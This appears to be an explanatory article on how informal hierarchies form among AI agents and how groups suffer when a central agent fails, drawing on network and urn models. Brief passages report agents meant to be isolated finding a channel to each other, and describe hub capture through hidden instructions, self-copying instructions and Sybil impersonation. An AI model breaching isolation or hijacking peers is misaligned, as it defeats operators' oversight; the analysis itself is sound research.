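# Fragility of Informal Hierarchies Among Cooperating AI Agents

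## What informal hierarchies among AI agents are and how their fragility is measured

An informal hierarchy among AI agents is a lasting pattern in which some agents depend on or defer to others, although nobody who built or ran the system assigned those ranks. Such patterns can form quickly. According to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages in July 2026, and one of them came to send roughly a tenth of all work assignments during its active periods. A hierarchy's fragility is measured by how much worse the rest of the group performs after an agent near the top fails, and how long the group takes to recover.

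Three questions about a hierarchy usually need separate evidence: whether it formed, whether the group depended on it, and whether the group could replace what it lost. Agents may form a hierarchy without depending on it, for example by copying a busy peer on matters they could have settled alone. A group may also depend heavily on one agent and still lose little when it goes, if another takes over within minutes.

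### Agents, groups and ranks

An agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act towards a goal as well as answer questions. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe a three-step loop in which the model plans how to make progress, acts on its surroundings (for example, by running a command or editing a file), and observes the outcome before starting again. Ordinary software around the model turns its text into actions and the results back into text.

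A multi-agent system contains at least two agents that can affect what the others do or know. One model started ten times with the same instructions makes ten agents, each with its own record of what it has seen. Reid and colleagues count as a link any channel through which one agent affects another, including a file that one writes and another reads, so agents can be linked without talking to each other. This broad definition fits current practice. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, they found that deliberate coordination between agents was still rare outside coding tools, but agents working for different people in the same firm could encounter each other through common documents, calendars and codebases. Places like these, where agents leave material for one another, are shared channels. Nobody assigns ranks to the agents that use a shared calendar, so any ranks that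 arise there will be informal.

In an assigned hierarchy, by contrast, the builders fix the roles in advance. In many coding tools, for example, a lead agent splits a task and hands the pieces to worker agents. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compares the two arrangements. The researchers gave four copies of one model a problem whose decisive facts were divided among them. Each copy could either read one message or give its right to read to another copy. In about a third of the runs, one copy collected enough rights to read everything, though nobody had assigned it that role. Groups that could transfer rights solved 68% of the problems, against 50% for groups that could not. When the researchers gave all the rights to one copy at the start, the figure rose to 86%, with about half the computation. Informal ranks often fail to form. Of the five other models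 in the experiment, four never produced a copy that could read everything, and the fifth did so in fewer than one run in twenty.

Those central readers held their position for only one problem, which is a weak sense of "lasting". The same difficulty appears in *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of three simulated agents that learned to push a box together. Depending on the random starting values of the agents' networks, either one agent dominated throughout or dominance passed from agent to agent as the work changed from pushing straight to turning. No accepted threshold separates a hierarchy from a temporary arrangement, so a claim that a hierarchy exists means little without a stated duration, such as a few messages, a whole task or several days.

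Formal and informal hierarchies can coexist. A team may have an official lead agent while in practice the other workers all rely on one worker's notes. The designers will then have planned for the loss of the lead but not of the note-taker.

### What one agent needs from another

An agent can depend on a peer for at least four things.

- Information: an agent writing a sales forecast needs figures that only a peer has collected.
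- Access, meaning credentials, tools or permission to write: an agent in the personnel department needs an IT agent to open accounts for a new employee, an example from Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*.
- Approval: a coding agent cannot add its change to the product until a reviewing agent accepts it.
- Direction: a worker agent that has finished its task waits for a peer to hand it the next one.

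Information, credentials, approval and direction deserve separate treatment because losing each one affects the group differently. Agents can copy information around the group before its holder disappears. Credentials are harder to spread, and spreading them is often a security breach. When an approving agent disappears, the group either stalls or continues without the check, and continuing may look like a smooth recovery to anyone who measures only output. Direction is probably the easiest of the four to replace, because a capable agent can often find useful work by itself, though it may duplicate a peer's work.

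An agent can also gain rank through direction on very little basis. In their 2026 framework, Reid and colleagues list as a risk factor the tendency of agents to treat requests from other agents as authorised. If an agent simply starts issuing tasks, others may therefore carry them out. Access has a related weakness, which security engineers call the confused deputy problem, in which an agent without permission persuades one that has it to act on its behalf. The agent with the credential is then central to the group's work, regardless of what anyone thinks of its judgement.

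### Drawing the dependence and measuring it

A dependency graph is a diagram with an arrow from each agent to every agent whose output, access or approval it needs (instructions count as output). An agent on which many others depend, directly or through intermediaries, is a hub. A hub that assigns work or settles disputes is a coordinator. A single point of failure is any part whose loss stops the whole system. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* advises assessors to look for single points of failure by asking which critical functions only one agent can perform. A shared channel can also be a single point of failure. If all communication passes through one message board, deleting the board cuts the agents off from one another even though each agent still works.

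Researchers can learn most of what they want to know about a hub from three simple measures. The easiest is its share of all requests, which an observer can count from logs. This share reflects only volume, so an observer relying on it will miss an agent that receives one request a day for the only working password. The second measure is whether removing the agent splits the graph, leaving some agents with no path to the rest. The size of the largest group that stays connected shows how severe the split is. The third is the removal test, in which the experimenter removes the agent, either from the real system or in simulation, and subtracts the group's score without it from the score with it. A full removal test also records how long the score takes to recover. The test is called a targeted removal if the experimenter removes the most depended-on agent rather than a random one.

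In a star of ten agents, one agent is in the centre and the other nine are linked only to it. If one agent is lost at random, there is a 90% chance that it is an outer agent, which leaves the other nine connected. There is a 10% chance that it is the centre, which leaves nine agents with no links, so the largest connected group has one member. The average size of the largest connected group is therefore 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2. In a ring of ten agents, each agent is linked to two neighbours, so losing any agent leaves the other nine connected in a chain, and the average is 9. For the share of requests, this example assumes that each outer agent in the star sends its requests to the centre and that each agent in the ring sends its requests to the next agent around the ring.

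| Ten agents | Star | Ring |
|---|---|---|
| Busiest agent's share of requests | 100% | 10% |
| Largest connected group after one random loss (average) | 8.2 | 9 |
| Largest connected group after losing the most central agent | 1 | 9 |
| Largest connected group after two random losses (average) | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Largest connected group after the two worst losses | 1 | 4 |

The star and the ring hardly differ when agents are removed at random. With two removals, the star does slightly better, because most pairs of agents don't include its centre, while removing most pairs splits the ring in two. The star's weakness appears only when its centre is deliberately removed. An evaluation that switches off agents at random and reports the average can therefore pass a group that would break apart if it lost one particular agent.

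Staying connected is a lenient standard, however, because it assumes that agents can reroute their work along whatever links remain. Suppose instead that each agent in the ring cannot work without the output of the next. Removing one agent then stops the agent that relied on it, then the agent that relied on that one, and so on until none work. In the star, suppose the nine outer agents need the centre and the centre needs none of them. Losing an outer agent stops no one else, while losing the centre stops everyone, so on average 8.1 agents still work after a random loss (0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 0). The ring now does far worse than the star. A diagram of the links therefore shows little about fragility unless one also knows which needs are strict and which can be met another way.

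### How a hub fails

The simplest failure is that the hub stops because its run ends, it crashes or someone switches it off. The effect depends on the hub's function. *PublicAgent* (2025) tests the effect of removing each role from a team of agents that analyse public data. Without the agent that finds the data, or the one that analyses it, the system produced nothing meaningful in 243 to 280 cases. Without the agent that interprets the user's intent, or the one that writes the report, the system kept working but the quality dropped. This team's roles were assigned, but the difference between these outcomes does not depend on that.

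A hub can also slow down. In the experiment by He and colleagues, groups that organised themselves spent about two thirds of their output on coordination, mostly on negotiating who should receive the reading rights and otherwise on waiting for the hub to report back. The researchers calculate that without the waiting, groups with a hub would have beaten a pool of independent agents using the same amount of computing. That is a very demanding comparison, because the pool counts as right whenever any one of its agents is right. Nothing failed in these runs, but the agents used computing while they waited because they had routed their work through one peer.

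A hub that gives wrong output while appearing to work normally is often worse for the group than one that goes silent, because silence at least prompts someone to look for the cause. *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examines a star in which six outer agents send their judgements to a central one, whose conclusion becomes the group's answer, so the group can be wrong even when all six are right. Later agents may not correct an error either. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak of a chain in which one agent plans, another carries out the plan and a third criticises the result. A flawed plan at the first step was the largest single predictor of failure, and the downstream agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors that reached them. Agents can also mislead each other when they discuss a question as equals. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*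 (2026) compares the same agents on the same questions with and without communication. On hard questions, a substantial fraction of the agents that were right alone became wrong after hearing from others. Some wrong agents also became right, so the evidence is against trusting agreement, not against communication itself.

Finally, an outsider may impersonate or capture the hub. Impersonation means acting under the hub's name, which requires no break-in on a message board where agents can sign any name they like. Capture means taking control of the hub, for instance through instructions hidden in a message that it reads. Reid and colleagues describe malicious instructions that copy themselves from agent to agent, and the Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many independent agents that can then vouch for each other. After an impersonation or capture, the group will follow the attacker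 as promptly as it followed the hub, because the attacker inherits the deference that the hub had earned.

A removal test reproduces only one kind of failure, in which an agent stops working. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) shows one way to broaden the test. It measures how far a team's score falls when an agent is absent and when the same agent hallucinates (produces false content), with false material injected at weak, medium and strong levels. The two drops can differ. For example, a group may notice within seconds that its fact-checker is gone but rely for hours on one that is wrong.

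### Central and irreplaceable are different properties

An agent's centrality is how many other agents depend on it or reach others through it. Its irreplaceability depends on what the group still lacks after having time to adapt to its loss. In the star, the graph before a failure doesn't show whether the centre can be replaced. If each outer agent keeps a list of the others and any of them can do the central job, losing the centre interrupts the group only briefly. The loss is permanent if the centre held the only password.

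The best evidence on this point comes from *Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which studied teams of four to six agents on four sets of test tasks. In some runs it removed agents, and in others it kept an agent's role and instructions but swapped the model that filled the role. On a planning task set in Minecraft, it scored how evenly importance was spread over a team, where 1 means that every agent matters equally. In teams under a central lead agent, the score was 0.58 when agents were removed and 0.93 when models were swapped. A few agents, above all the lead agent, stood out under removal, but none stood out much under swapping. In those teams the position mattered a good deal and the particular model filling it mattered fairly little, which is encouraging if a replacement has to take over.

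Spare capacity also affects the measurement. On a set of office tasks, two agents in the team had the same role, handling customer records and email, and adding the second brought no gain. Removing one agent at a time then gives most of the team an importance near zero. This means the group can spare any one of them, but the work may still be important, and removing both agents that share a role might well hurt. Lu and colleagues therefore also computed Shapley values, which average what an agent adds over every possible smaller team, and these did reflect the duplicated work. A spare that runs on the same model may share the original's errors, so a second agent in a role does not always add a second chance of success. On the same tasks, removing the agent that the estimates marked as the best one to drop even raised the success rate by 3.5 percentage points.

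Asking a model to imagine the hub's removal saves money, but an agent's prediction that its group would cope is poor evidence that it would. When Lu and colleagues tested such predictions on the planning task, they disagreed with the real outcome in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly by predicting success where the team failed. Stronger models were not consistently more accurate.

In these tests the removed agent was missing from the start of the task, so they do not capture a risk that matters for informal hierarchies in particular. A real hub usually fails partway through, after it has built up knowledge that exists nowhere else. Ten identical copies of a model are interchangeable at first, but after three days of work one of them may have information that a fresh copy lacks, such as why the group abandoned an approach or which peer holds which file. In business, the loss an organisation would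 suffer if one particular person left is called key-person risk. To measure the equivalent among agents, the experimenter has to remove the hub late in the task and observe how the group performs afterwards.

### Why a graph of messages is only a proxy

Outsiders mostly see only the messages in a group of agents, so the usual dependency graph is in practice a message graph. It includes some dependencies that don't exist and misses some that do.

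Agents can exchange messages without depending on them. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) trained pairs of agents on simple games with a message channel. They found cases in which a message reliably revealed what its sender was about to do but did not change the receiver's behaviour at all, which they called positive signaling without positive listening. To test for listening, they altered the message and checked whether the receiver acted differently. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) applies a finer version of this test to agents that exchange internal model states instead of text. The receiver gets the real message, no message, one from an unrelated problem, or one it produced itself. The last comparison is the most informative, because if a self-made message works as well as the real one, the receiver did not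 need a peer. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) studied Moltbook, a social network for AI agents with over two million accounts, and described what they saw as "interaction without influence". A map of who replies to whom on such a site would contain many links but might show almost no dependence.

Message records can also miss dependence between agents. One agent may build on files that another maintains without the two ever exchanging a message. Agents may also fail together because they run on the same model and share its weaknesses. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* uses a separate graph to represent the dependence between agents' answers that exists before they communicate. In their box-pushing study, Chen and colleagues measured dependence without using messages. They calculated how much each agent's next action would change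 if another agent's state changed slightly, then added up these sensitivities to find which agents influenced which others. This calculation requires access to the inside of the agents' networks, which an outside observer of a commercial system will rarely have.

Where researchers can re-run the group, they can test the links between agents one at a time. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, blocked only one message link, ran the team again and compared both the score and the stability of the answer. When they cut links at random from teams laid out by an automatic designer, most cuts lowered accuracy, but a few left it unchanged or improved it, and the team's diagram did not show in advance which those would be. The method is sound but requires many runs. It takes five for the intact team and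 five more for each blocked link, so ten agents that all write to each other, with 90 links between them, would need 455 runs for a single question. Among 1,200 agents there are about 1.4 million possible links, and a live incident cannot be re-run, so investigators of large groups have little choice but to begin by counting messages.

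## Mathematical models of how dependence concentrates and what breaks when a hub is lost

In message logs, a few agents often receive most of the requests. Several simple mathematical models produce this pattern among agents of equal ability, so the pattern alone does not show that those few are better than the others. Other models calculate how well the remaining members of a finished network stay connected after some are removed. Most of these models predate AI agents, so their results apply to such agents only where the models' assumptions hold.

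### Two equally good helpers

Suppose a group has two helpers, A and B, that answer questions equally well. An agent with a question picks one at random, weighting each helper by one plus the number of questions it has already answered. Each helper is equally likely to get the first question. If A gets it, A's weight rises to 2 while B's stays at 1, so A gets the second question with probability 2/3. The chance that A answers both questions is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance that B answers both is also 1/3, which leaves a 1/3 chance that each answers one.

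This is the Pólya urn, usually described as an urn with one red and one black ball, from which someone repeatedly draws a ball and returns it with another of the same colour. Every split remains equally likely however long the process runs, so after 100 questions A is as likely to have answered 3 as 50. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) reports that A's share eventually settles at a random value, uniform between 0 and 1. The busier helper's share is therefore uniform between one half and 1, averaging three quarters and exceeding 90% in one run out of five. With ten equally good helpers, the busiest averages 29% of the questions, against 10% under an even split.

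Early luck has a lasting effect. The helper that gets the first question ends up busier in three quarters of runs. If a helper has answered 80 of the first 100 questions, its final share will usually be within 8 percentage points of 79%. The textbook *Finite Markov chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* (2025) notes that the first handful of steps largely determine the long-run proportion.

One log of requests cannot show whether such a hub is better than its peers or was merely lucky. Pemantle explains that, in the urn, the probability of a sequence of draws depends only on the totals, not their order. A run in which A drifts to 80% therefore looks exactly like one in which agents had a fixed 80% preference for A from the start. Telling the two apart requires several fresh starts, because only a better helper will keep winning. A high share of requests is weak evidence that the group depends on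 A, because if A was only lucky, B can answer the same questions just as well and the group loses nothing when A disappears.

A variant called Friedman's urn removes the long-run imbalance by adding a little weight to the other helper each time one is chosen. Pemantle notes that the shares then converge to one half, even if the chosen helper gains 1,000 units and the other gains 1. But convergence can be extremely slow. Suppose agents ignore past use and pick at random one time in ten, which has the same effect on average. Halving the expected imbalance then takes about 1,000 times as many questions, so a group with a lopsided split after 100 questions would need about 100,000 to get halfway back to equality.

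### When one helper takes everything

Agents may favour the busier helper more than proportionally. Suppose they choose each helper with probability proportional to the square of one plus the number of questions it has already answered. Once A has answered the first question, the weights are 4 and 1, so A gets the second question with probability 80%. If A keeps being chosen, the probability rises to 90% for the third question and 94% for the fourth. The product of all these probabilities, continued indefinitely, is the chance that B never gets a question, which is 54%. Under the proportional rule, B is certain to get one eventually.

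*Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition* (2014) includes the general condition, due to the mathematician Rubin. Let W(x) be a helper's weight when its count is x. If the sum 1/W(1) + 1/W(2) + 1/W(3) + … is finite, one helper gets all but a finite number of the questions. For W(x) = x the sum grows without limit, so both helpers stay in use. For W(x) = x² it is about 1.64, so one of them takes over. To explain this, suppose each helper has its own clock and its wait at count x averages 1/W(x). If the waits add up to a finite time, a helper can get through infinitely many questions in that time. The first to do so takes over, because the other has had only a finite number by then. Any power of past use above 1 is enough, although the takeover may be very slow if the power is only slightly above 1.

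Venkatesh and Cui (2026), in *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, studied groups of 8 to 512 agents that all had the same language model, prompt and tools. They tracked claims, meaning intermediate results that other agents could extend, dispute or merge. Claims that had already attracted activity were more likely to attract more, and this effect was stronger in larger groups. In large groups, the busiest tenth of the active agents did up to about 34% of the work, compared with the 10% they would have done if it were shared equally.

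This is good evidence that work concentrates among copies of one model, but it does not show that one agent would take over completely. The advantage levelled off among the busiest claims, and a weight that stops growing cannot satisfy Rubin's condition. Some of the groups also had a star-shaped or hierarchical layout, which would concentrate the work anyway. A claim may also stay busy because it is important to the task, the same problem that makes luck and quality hard to separate in the urn. It is more worrying that merging did not keep up with the rest of the activity. The rate at which groups combined competing results fell from 0.21 in small groups with short chains of work to 0.07 in the largest chains among 512 agents, so much of what passed through the busiest agents was unresolved disagreement.

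### Early arrivals in a growing group

The urn has a fixed set of helpers, but in many groups new agents keep arriving. Barabási and Albert's *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks* (1999) describes a network that gains one member at each step. The newcomer makes m links, and the chance of linking to a given member is proportional to the number of links that member already has. This rule is called preferential attachment.

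Members that join early tend to gain the most links. If each newcomer makes m links, the network has mt links after t steps, and therefore 2mt link ends. A member with k links gains on average m × k/(2mt) = k/(2t) links in the next step, so a member that joined at step s has about m√(t/s) links at step t. With two links per newcomer and 1,000 steps, the member that joined at step 10 has about 20 links and the one that joined at step 500 has about 3, although they differ only in age. The fraction of members with k links approaches 2m²/k³, so members with twice as many links are one-eighth as common.

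Barabási and Albert showed that growth and a preference for linking to well-connected members are both necessary. Highly connected members practically disappeared when newcomers linked at random. When nobody new arrived but the linking continued, every member eventually had a link to every other. Real networks fit the formula only loosely. The exponent is 3 in the model, but it was about 2.1 for web pages, 2.3 for film actors who had worked together and 4 for an electricity grid.

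Growth also limits how dominant a single hub can become. The oldest member's links increase only with the square root of the size of the group. If each newcomer forms two links, the oldest member would be linked to about 63 members of a group of 1,000, or 6%, but to only 0.6% of a group of 100,000. In the urn model, the leader keeps its share indefinitely. Preferential attachment in a growing group therefore tends to produce many hubs of moderate size.

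An agent's role can matter more than luck or age in determining how central it becomes. In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) let networks of language-model agents form over 100 steps. At each step a program proposed partners, favouring whichever type of agent already had more communication, and the agent that received a message decided how much further exchange to allow. The program's preference built part of the preferential attachment into the experiment, but the agents' own decisions still made a difference. Agents told to explain answers generally became more central than agents told to verify them, both when all ran on the same model and when the verifiers ran on a stronger one.

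Zhang and Krishnamurthy also give a mathematical model in which each type's share of communication converges to a single value. The model's average error against the simulated networks was 10% to 13%. This convergence need not conflict with the urn model, where any final share is possible, because the theorem assumes that a single stable outcome exists and covers types of agent rather than individuals. Prompts may therefore determine that an explainer becomes the hub, with luck deciding which one.

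### Contests and forgetting

Agents never forget in the urn model or under preferential attachment. *Phase diagram of a model of self-organizing hierarchies* (Bonabeau and colleagues, 1995) introduced a model in which forgetting is central, to explain dominance among animals. Animals move around a grid and fight when they meet, and each win makes the next more likely.

Lacasa and Luque describe the rules of the Bonabeau model in *Bonabeau hierarchy models revisited*. Every agent starts with a status of 0. When agents i and j meet, i wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(η(hⱼ − hᵢ))), where hᵢ and hⱼ are their statuses and η controls how much status matters. With η = 1, an agent that is 2 points ahead wins 88% of the time. The winner gains 1 point and the loser loses F points. After each round, every agent's status shrinks by a fraction μ, which represents forgetting.

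Contests increase the gaps between agents and forgetting reduces them. To find the balance, Lacasa and Luque drop the grid and let ρ be the chance that an agent competes in a given round. In a large group, equality is stable as long as

ρ < 4μ / (η(1 − μ)(1 + F)).

If η and F both equal 1 and agents forget 10% of their status each round, the threshold is 0.22, so ranks form once agents compete in more than 22% of rounds. If they forget 20%, the threshold rises to 0.5. If they forget more than a third, the threshold exceeds 1, so ranks never form even if agents compete in every round.

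Among AI agents, the loose equivalent of a fight is a group adopting one agent's proposal over another's. Forgetting has a closer equivalent, since an agent that starts each task with an empty memory has no record of who was right last time. Under these rules, regular fresh starts would keep a group equal, while a shared file of past successes would push it towards a hierarchy. Nobody has measured η or μ for AI agents, so the thresholds are only illustrations.

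Physicists have disagreed about how sharp the threshold is. Stauffer, in *Phase transition in hierarchy model of Bonabeau et al*, attributes the sudden change in the original model to simulations that had not reached a steady state, and proposes a new rule that restores the sudden change. Lacasa and Luque derive a threshold for the original model, but find that equality is always stable in Stauffer's version, so ranks appear only if the agents start out unequal enough. Malarz, Stauffer and Kułakowski, in *Bonabeau model on a fully connected graph*, let every agent meet every other and find that the critical memory setting depends on how unequal the agents are at the start. Ranks may therefore survive a level of forgetting that would have stopped them from forming, so clearing memories more often might not dissolve an existing hierarchy.

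The rules also do not determine who ends up on top. Miyaguchi, Miki and Hamada (2020), in *A piecewise linear model of self-organized hierarchy formation*, analysed a simplified version with 32 agents. Under the same rules, an upper class of 8 agents and one of 12 were both stable, and which one emerged depended on the starting conditions and chance. They also cite experiments in which fish often formed a different ranking when reunited after a long separation.

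### Mao and Tino's evolutionary model

The agents in Bonabeau's model start out identical. *From Cooperation to Hierarchy* (Mao and Tino, 2026) instead examines how small differences in ability might grow into ranks. Its simulated agents search for food, reproduce and die. Each has an ability score fixed for life, and the first generation's scores come from a bell curve centred on 100.

Agents collect food in teams of three. One member becomes the speaker, who coordinates the others, and the other two are listeners. The probability that agent i becomes the speaker is

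exp(b·aᵢ) / [exp(b·a₁) + exp(b·a₂) + exp(b·a₃)],

where a is ability and b sets how strongly ability counts. This is called a softmax rule, and it greatly magnifies small gaps. If b is 1 and the abilities are 101, 100 and 99, the three agents speak with probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. If the chance were simply proportional to ability, each would speak about a third of the time.

The team then divides the food, and here rank feeds back into resources. Each agent has an expected dominance e, based on its percentile rank R in the team. For the speaker e is 0.5 + 0.5R, and for a listener it is 0.5R. The team's support for the speaker is

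d = 1 + the average over listeners of (speaker's a − listener's a) × (speaker's e − listener's e).

Agent i receives a share of the food proportional to 1 + d·aᵢ. Stronger support (a larger d) gives abler agents only slightly more when scores are near 100, because the 1 in the formula is negligible and d almost cancels out. If the agent with ability 101 speaks in the team above, d is about 2.17, and its share rises from 33.663% (at d = 1) to 33.665%. The feedback from rank to food is therefore very weak at the scale that Mao and Tino use, and the hierarchy in their simulations probably comes mostly from reproduction.

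Agents with higher ability have more offspring. A child's ability score is 90% of the abler parent's score plus 10% of the parents' average, so parents with scores of 102 and 100 have a child with a score of 101.9 before mutation. Mutation sometimes raises or lowers the score by a random amount, whose typical size is the mutation amplitude u. Because children take after the abler parent, mutations that raise ability tend to persist. Under the softmax rule, the resulting differences in ability make some agents regular speakers and others regular listeners.

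To measure the hierarchy, Mao and Tino use trophic incoherence, a statistic from the study of food webs. Let wᵢⱼ be the number of times that agent i listened to agent j. A calculation gives each agent a level h, chosen so that speakers sit as close as possible to one level above their listeners. The incoherence is the average squared miss:

F = Σ wᵢⱼ(hⱼ − hᵢ − 1)² / Σ wᵢⱼ.

If one of two agents always speaks, their levels differ by exactly 1 and F is 0. If they speak equally often, their levels are the same and F is 1. If one speaks three quarters of the time, which is the average imbalance in the urn, the best-fitting gap between their levels is 0.5 and F is 0.75 × 0.5² + 0.25 × 1.5² = 0.75. Mao and Tino count a hierarchy as stable if the median F across runs is below 0.45 and the runs agree closely. This is a demanding standard for two agents, because F falls below 0.45 only if one of them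 speaks more than 87% of the time.

However, F measures only how consistently influence runs in one direction. It is 0 for a star in which the centre speaks to nine listeners, and also for five separate pairs that each have a permanent speaker. Losing the busiest speaker would affect nine listeners in the star but only one among the pairs. Low incoherence therefore shows that ranks have formed, but not what would happen if the top agent disappeared. Mao and Tino leave resilience to the loss of agents for future work.

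Mao and Tino ran each combination of settings 20 times for 30,000 steps. With a mutation amplitude of 0.1 or less, F stayed above 0.9 and no stable hierarchy formed. At around 0.5 the outcome varied from run to run, and at 1 or 2 a strong hierarchy reliably formed. The spread of ability in the first generation mattered much less and mainly affected the early phase. This makes sense because the initial spread supplies variation only once, while mutation supplies it in every generation. The comparison depends on the ranges they tried, though, and a much wider initial spread might have had more effect.

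Most of this has no counterpart among copies of one AI model, which have no parents and whose underlying ability doesn't mutate from one copy to the next. The simulation's agents differ at birth and never learn, while AI copies start out the same and diverge as they accumulate notes, credentials and contacts. Taken literally, the model implies that identical copies would never form a stable hierarchy, because ability alone decides who speaks and both the mutation amplitude and the initial spread would be zero. In the urn and in Bonabeau's model, past success also counts, and identical agents do become unequal, as the agents in Venkatesh and Cui's experiments did. The finding about mutation is therefore a poor guide to AI agents, although it does suggest that a steady supply of new differences may matter more than a group's starting mix.

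### Removing members at random and by rank

When a network has hubs, the effect of losing members depends on which ones are lost, so average results can hide a serious weakness, as in the ten-agent star. Albert, Jeong and Barabási, in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), tested this on two artificial networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. One was scale-free, meaning that preferential attachment had given a few nodes very many links. The other was random, and most of its nodes had about the same number of links.

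They removed nodes either at random or starting with the most connected. After each removal, they measured the average number of links on the shortest path between two nodes and the size of the largest connected group. They repeated the test on maps of the internet and of part of the web.

| Network | Random removal | Targeted removal | Falls apart under targeted removal of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-free model | 5% removed: distance unchanged | 5% removed: distance doubles | 18% |
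| Random model | Distance rises steadily | About the same as random removal | 28% |
| Internet (6,209 nodes) | 2.5% removed: distance unchanged | 2.5% removed: distance more than triples | 3% |
| Web sample (325,729 pages) | Distance roughly constant | Distance rises | 6.7% |

A scale-free network withstands random losses because most of its nodes have few links, so a random removal usually hits one of those. It is vulnerable to targeted losses because many of its shortest paths run through a few hubs, and removing them forces messages onto longer paths. Longer paths would matter to AI agents too, since every agent that relays a message can delay or distort it.

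In the artificial network, 5% means 500 nodes, so the distance doubled only after the 500 best-connected nodes had been removed. This suggests that a large scale-free group could lose its top hub with little effect on its connections. The loss could affect a small group more, because its top hub may be its only one.

### Overload after a hub is lost

Losing a hub can do far more damage if its work moves to members that cannot handle it. Motter and Lai, in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, assume that every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of traffic along the shortest path. A node's load is the number of these paths that pass through it, and its capacity is (1 + α) times its normal load, so an α of 0.2 means 20% spare capacity. When a node disappears, traffic takes new routes, and any node whose load now exceeds its capacity also fails. This repeats until no node is overloaded.

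To see how such a cascade works, suppose four helpers handle 100 requests an hour and each can handle twice its normal load, so α is 1. When one fails, the others split its requests equally.

| Helper | Normal load | Capacity | Load after A fails | Load after D fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 100 | – | – |
| B | 20 | 40 | 36.7 | 50 (fails) |
| C | 20 | 40 | 36.7 | 50 (fails) |
| D | 10 | 20 | 26.7 (fails) | – |

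Losing A brings down the whole group, while losing any other helper causes no further failures. The three remaining helpers had a combined capacity of exactly 100 requests, so they could have done all the work. They failed because equal sharing overloaded the smallest helper. If they had divided A's requests in proportion to their normal loads, B and C would each have handled 40 requests and D 20, and all three would have survived. The way a group reassigns work can therefore matter as much as its spare capacity.

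In Motter and Lai's simulations of scale-free networks with about 5,000 nodes, removing one of the most heavily loaded nodes disconnected more than 3,000 others when α was 0.2. Even when α was 1, the largest connected group shrank by over 20%. Removing a node at random usually did little. When α was 0.05, a slightly denser scale-free network kept less than a tenth of its largest connected group after an attack, while a network in which every node had three links had no cascade.

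On a map of the western United States power grid, removing a heavily loaded node cut the largest connected group to less than half its original size, even with an α of 1. Removing the nodes with the most links did not cause a large cascade. The most heavily loaded node was not the one with the most links, so a test that chooses which node to remove by counting links can miss the one whose loss does the most damage.

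AI agents can become overloaded when they reach usage limits or receive more material than they can process. Motter and Lai's model removes failed nodes permanently, but an overloaded agent may just build up a queue. In the example above, D would then fall 6.7 requests further behind each hour, while B and C could each handle 3.3 more. The group could recover if D passed its surplus to them. The total collapse in the table is best read as a worst case for agents that crash under load and receive work without regard to their capacity.

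### Why a diagram with hubs can mislead

Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005), in *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet*, argue mainly that the number of links per node does not determine a network's shape. They dispute the idea that highly connected hubs hold the internet together. They drew four networks with the same distribution of links per node. In one, the best-connected nodes sat at the centre and everything depended on them. In another, modelled on the American academic network Abilene, the best-connected nodes were at the edge and each served many slow local users, so removing one cut off only its own users.

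Real router networks are closer to the Abilene design because a router can handle many slow connections or a few fast ones, but not many fast ones, and long cables are expensive. Engineers therefore build a core of fast routers with few links each. In the researchers' calculations, this design carried more than 100 times as much traffic as the network with central hubs. Even with many of its routers gone, the Abilene-style network outperformed the intact hub network.

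The objection has limits. Doyle and colleagues studied individual routers, whereas Albert and colleagues used a map of connections between whole networks, so their results do not directly contradict each other. Doyle and colleagues also note that links between web pages face hardly any physical limits. Sending a message to another AI agent likewise takes few resources, so the price of cables would not prevent central hubs from forming. Limited attention might help prevent them, since an agent with hundreds of correspondents can do little for each.

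More broadly, static models leave out much of the rerouting that real systems do. Albert and colleagues delete nodes and never let the remaining ones make new links. Motter and Lai let traffic reroute, but only along existing links. Doyle and colleagues measured robustness after rerouting for this reason, and they attribute the internet's resilience to procedures that detect damage and work around it. AI agents can reroute even more freely, because an agent that loses its usual contact can often write to any other agent whose name it knows. If each cut-off agent could make even one new link to the main group, the fragmentation in Albert and colleagues' experiments would largely disappear.

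Rerouting around a lost hub restores connections, but not passwords or knowledge that only the hub had. It can also spread the damage, since cascades in Motter and Lai's model happen when traffic moves to the remaining nodes and overloads them. Analyses that remove nodes one at a time leave out common-cause failure, in which one fault stops many copies of an AI model at once.

Modelling the loss of a hub as deletion also leaves out hubs that keep running while doing harm. Doyle and colleagues distinguish parts that "fail off", or disappear, from parts that "fail on", or misbehave while still connected. They argue that the internet copes very well with parts that fail off but is extremely vulnerable to parts that fail on, because worms and other attacks exploit the mechanisms that make it robust. Zhang and Krishnamurthy's experiment suggests a similar weakness among AI agents. They froze the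 networks their agents had formed, introduced false claims and ran five more rounds of communication, averaging the results over 50 questions. False claims from central agents spread faster and affected more of the network, while those from peripheral agents often stayed contained. True evidence from central agents also spread further. Accordingly, weakening messages from the dominant role improved accuracy modestly when that role was the less capable one and reduced accuracy when it was the more capable one.

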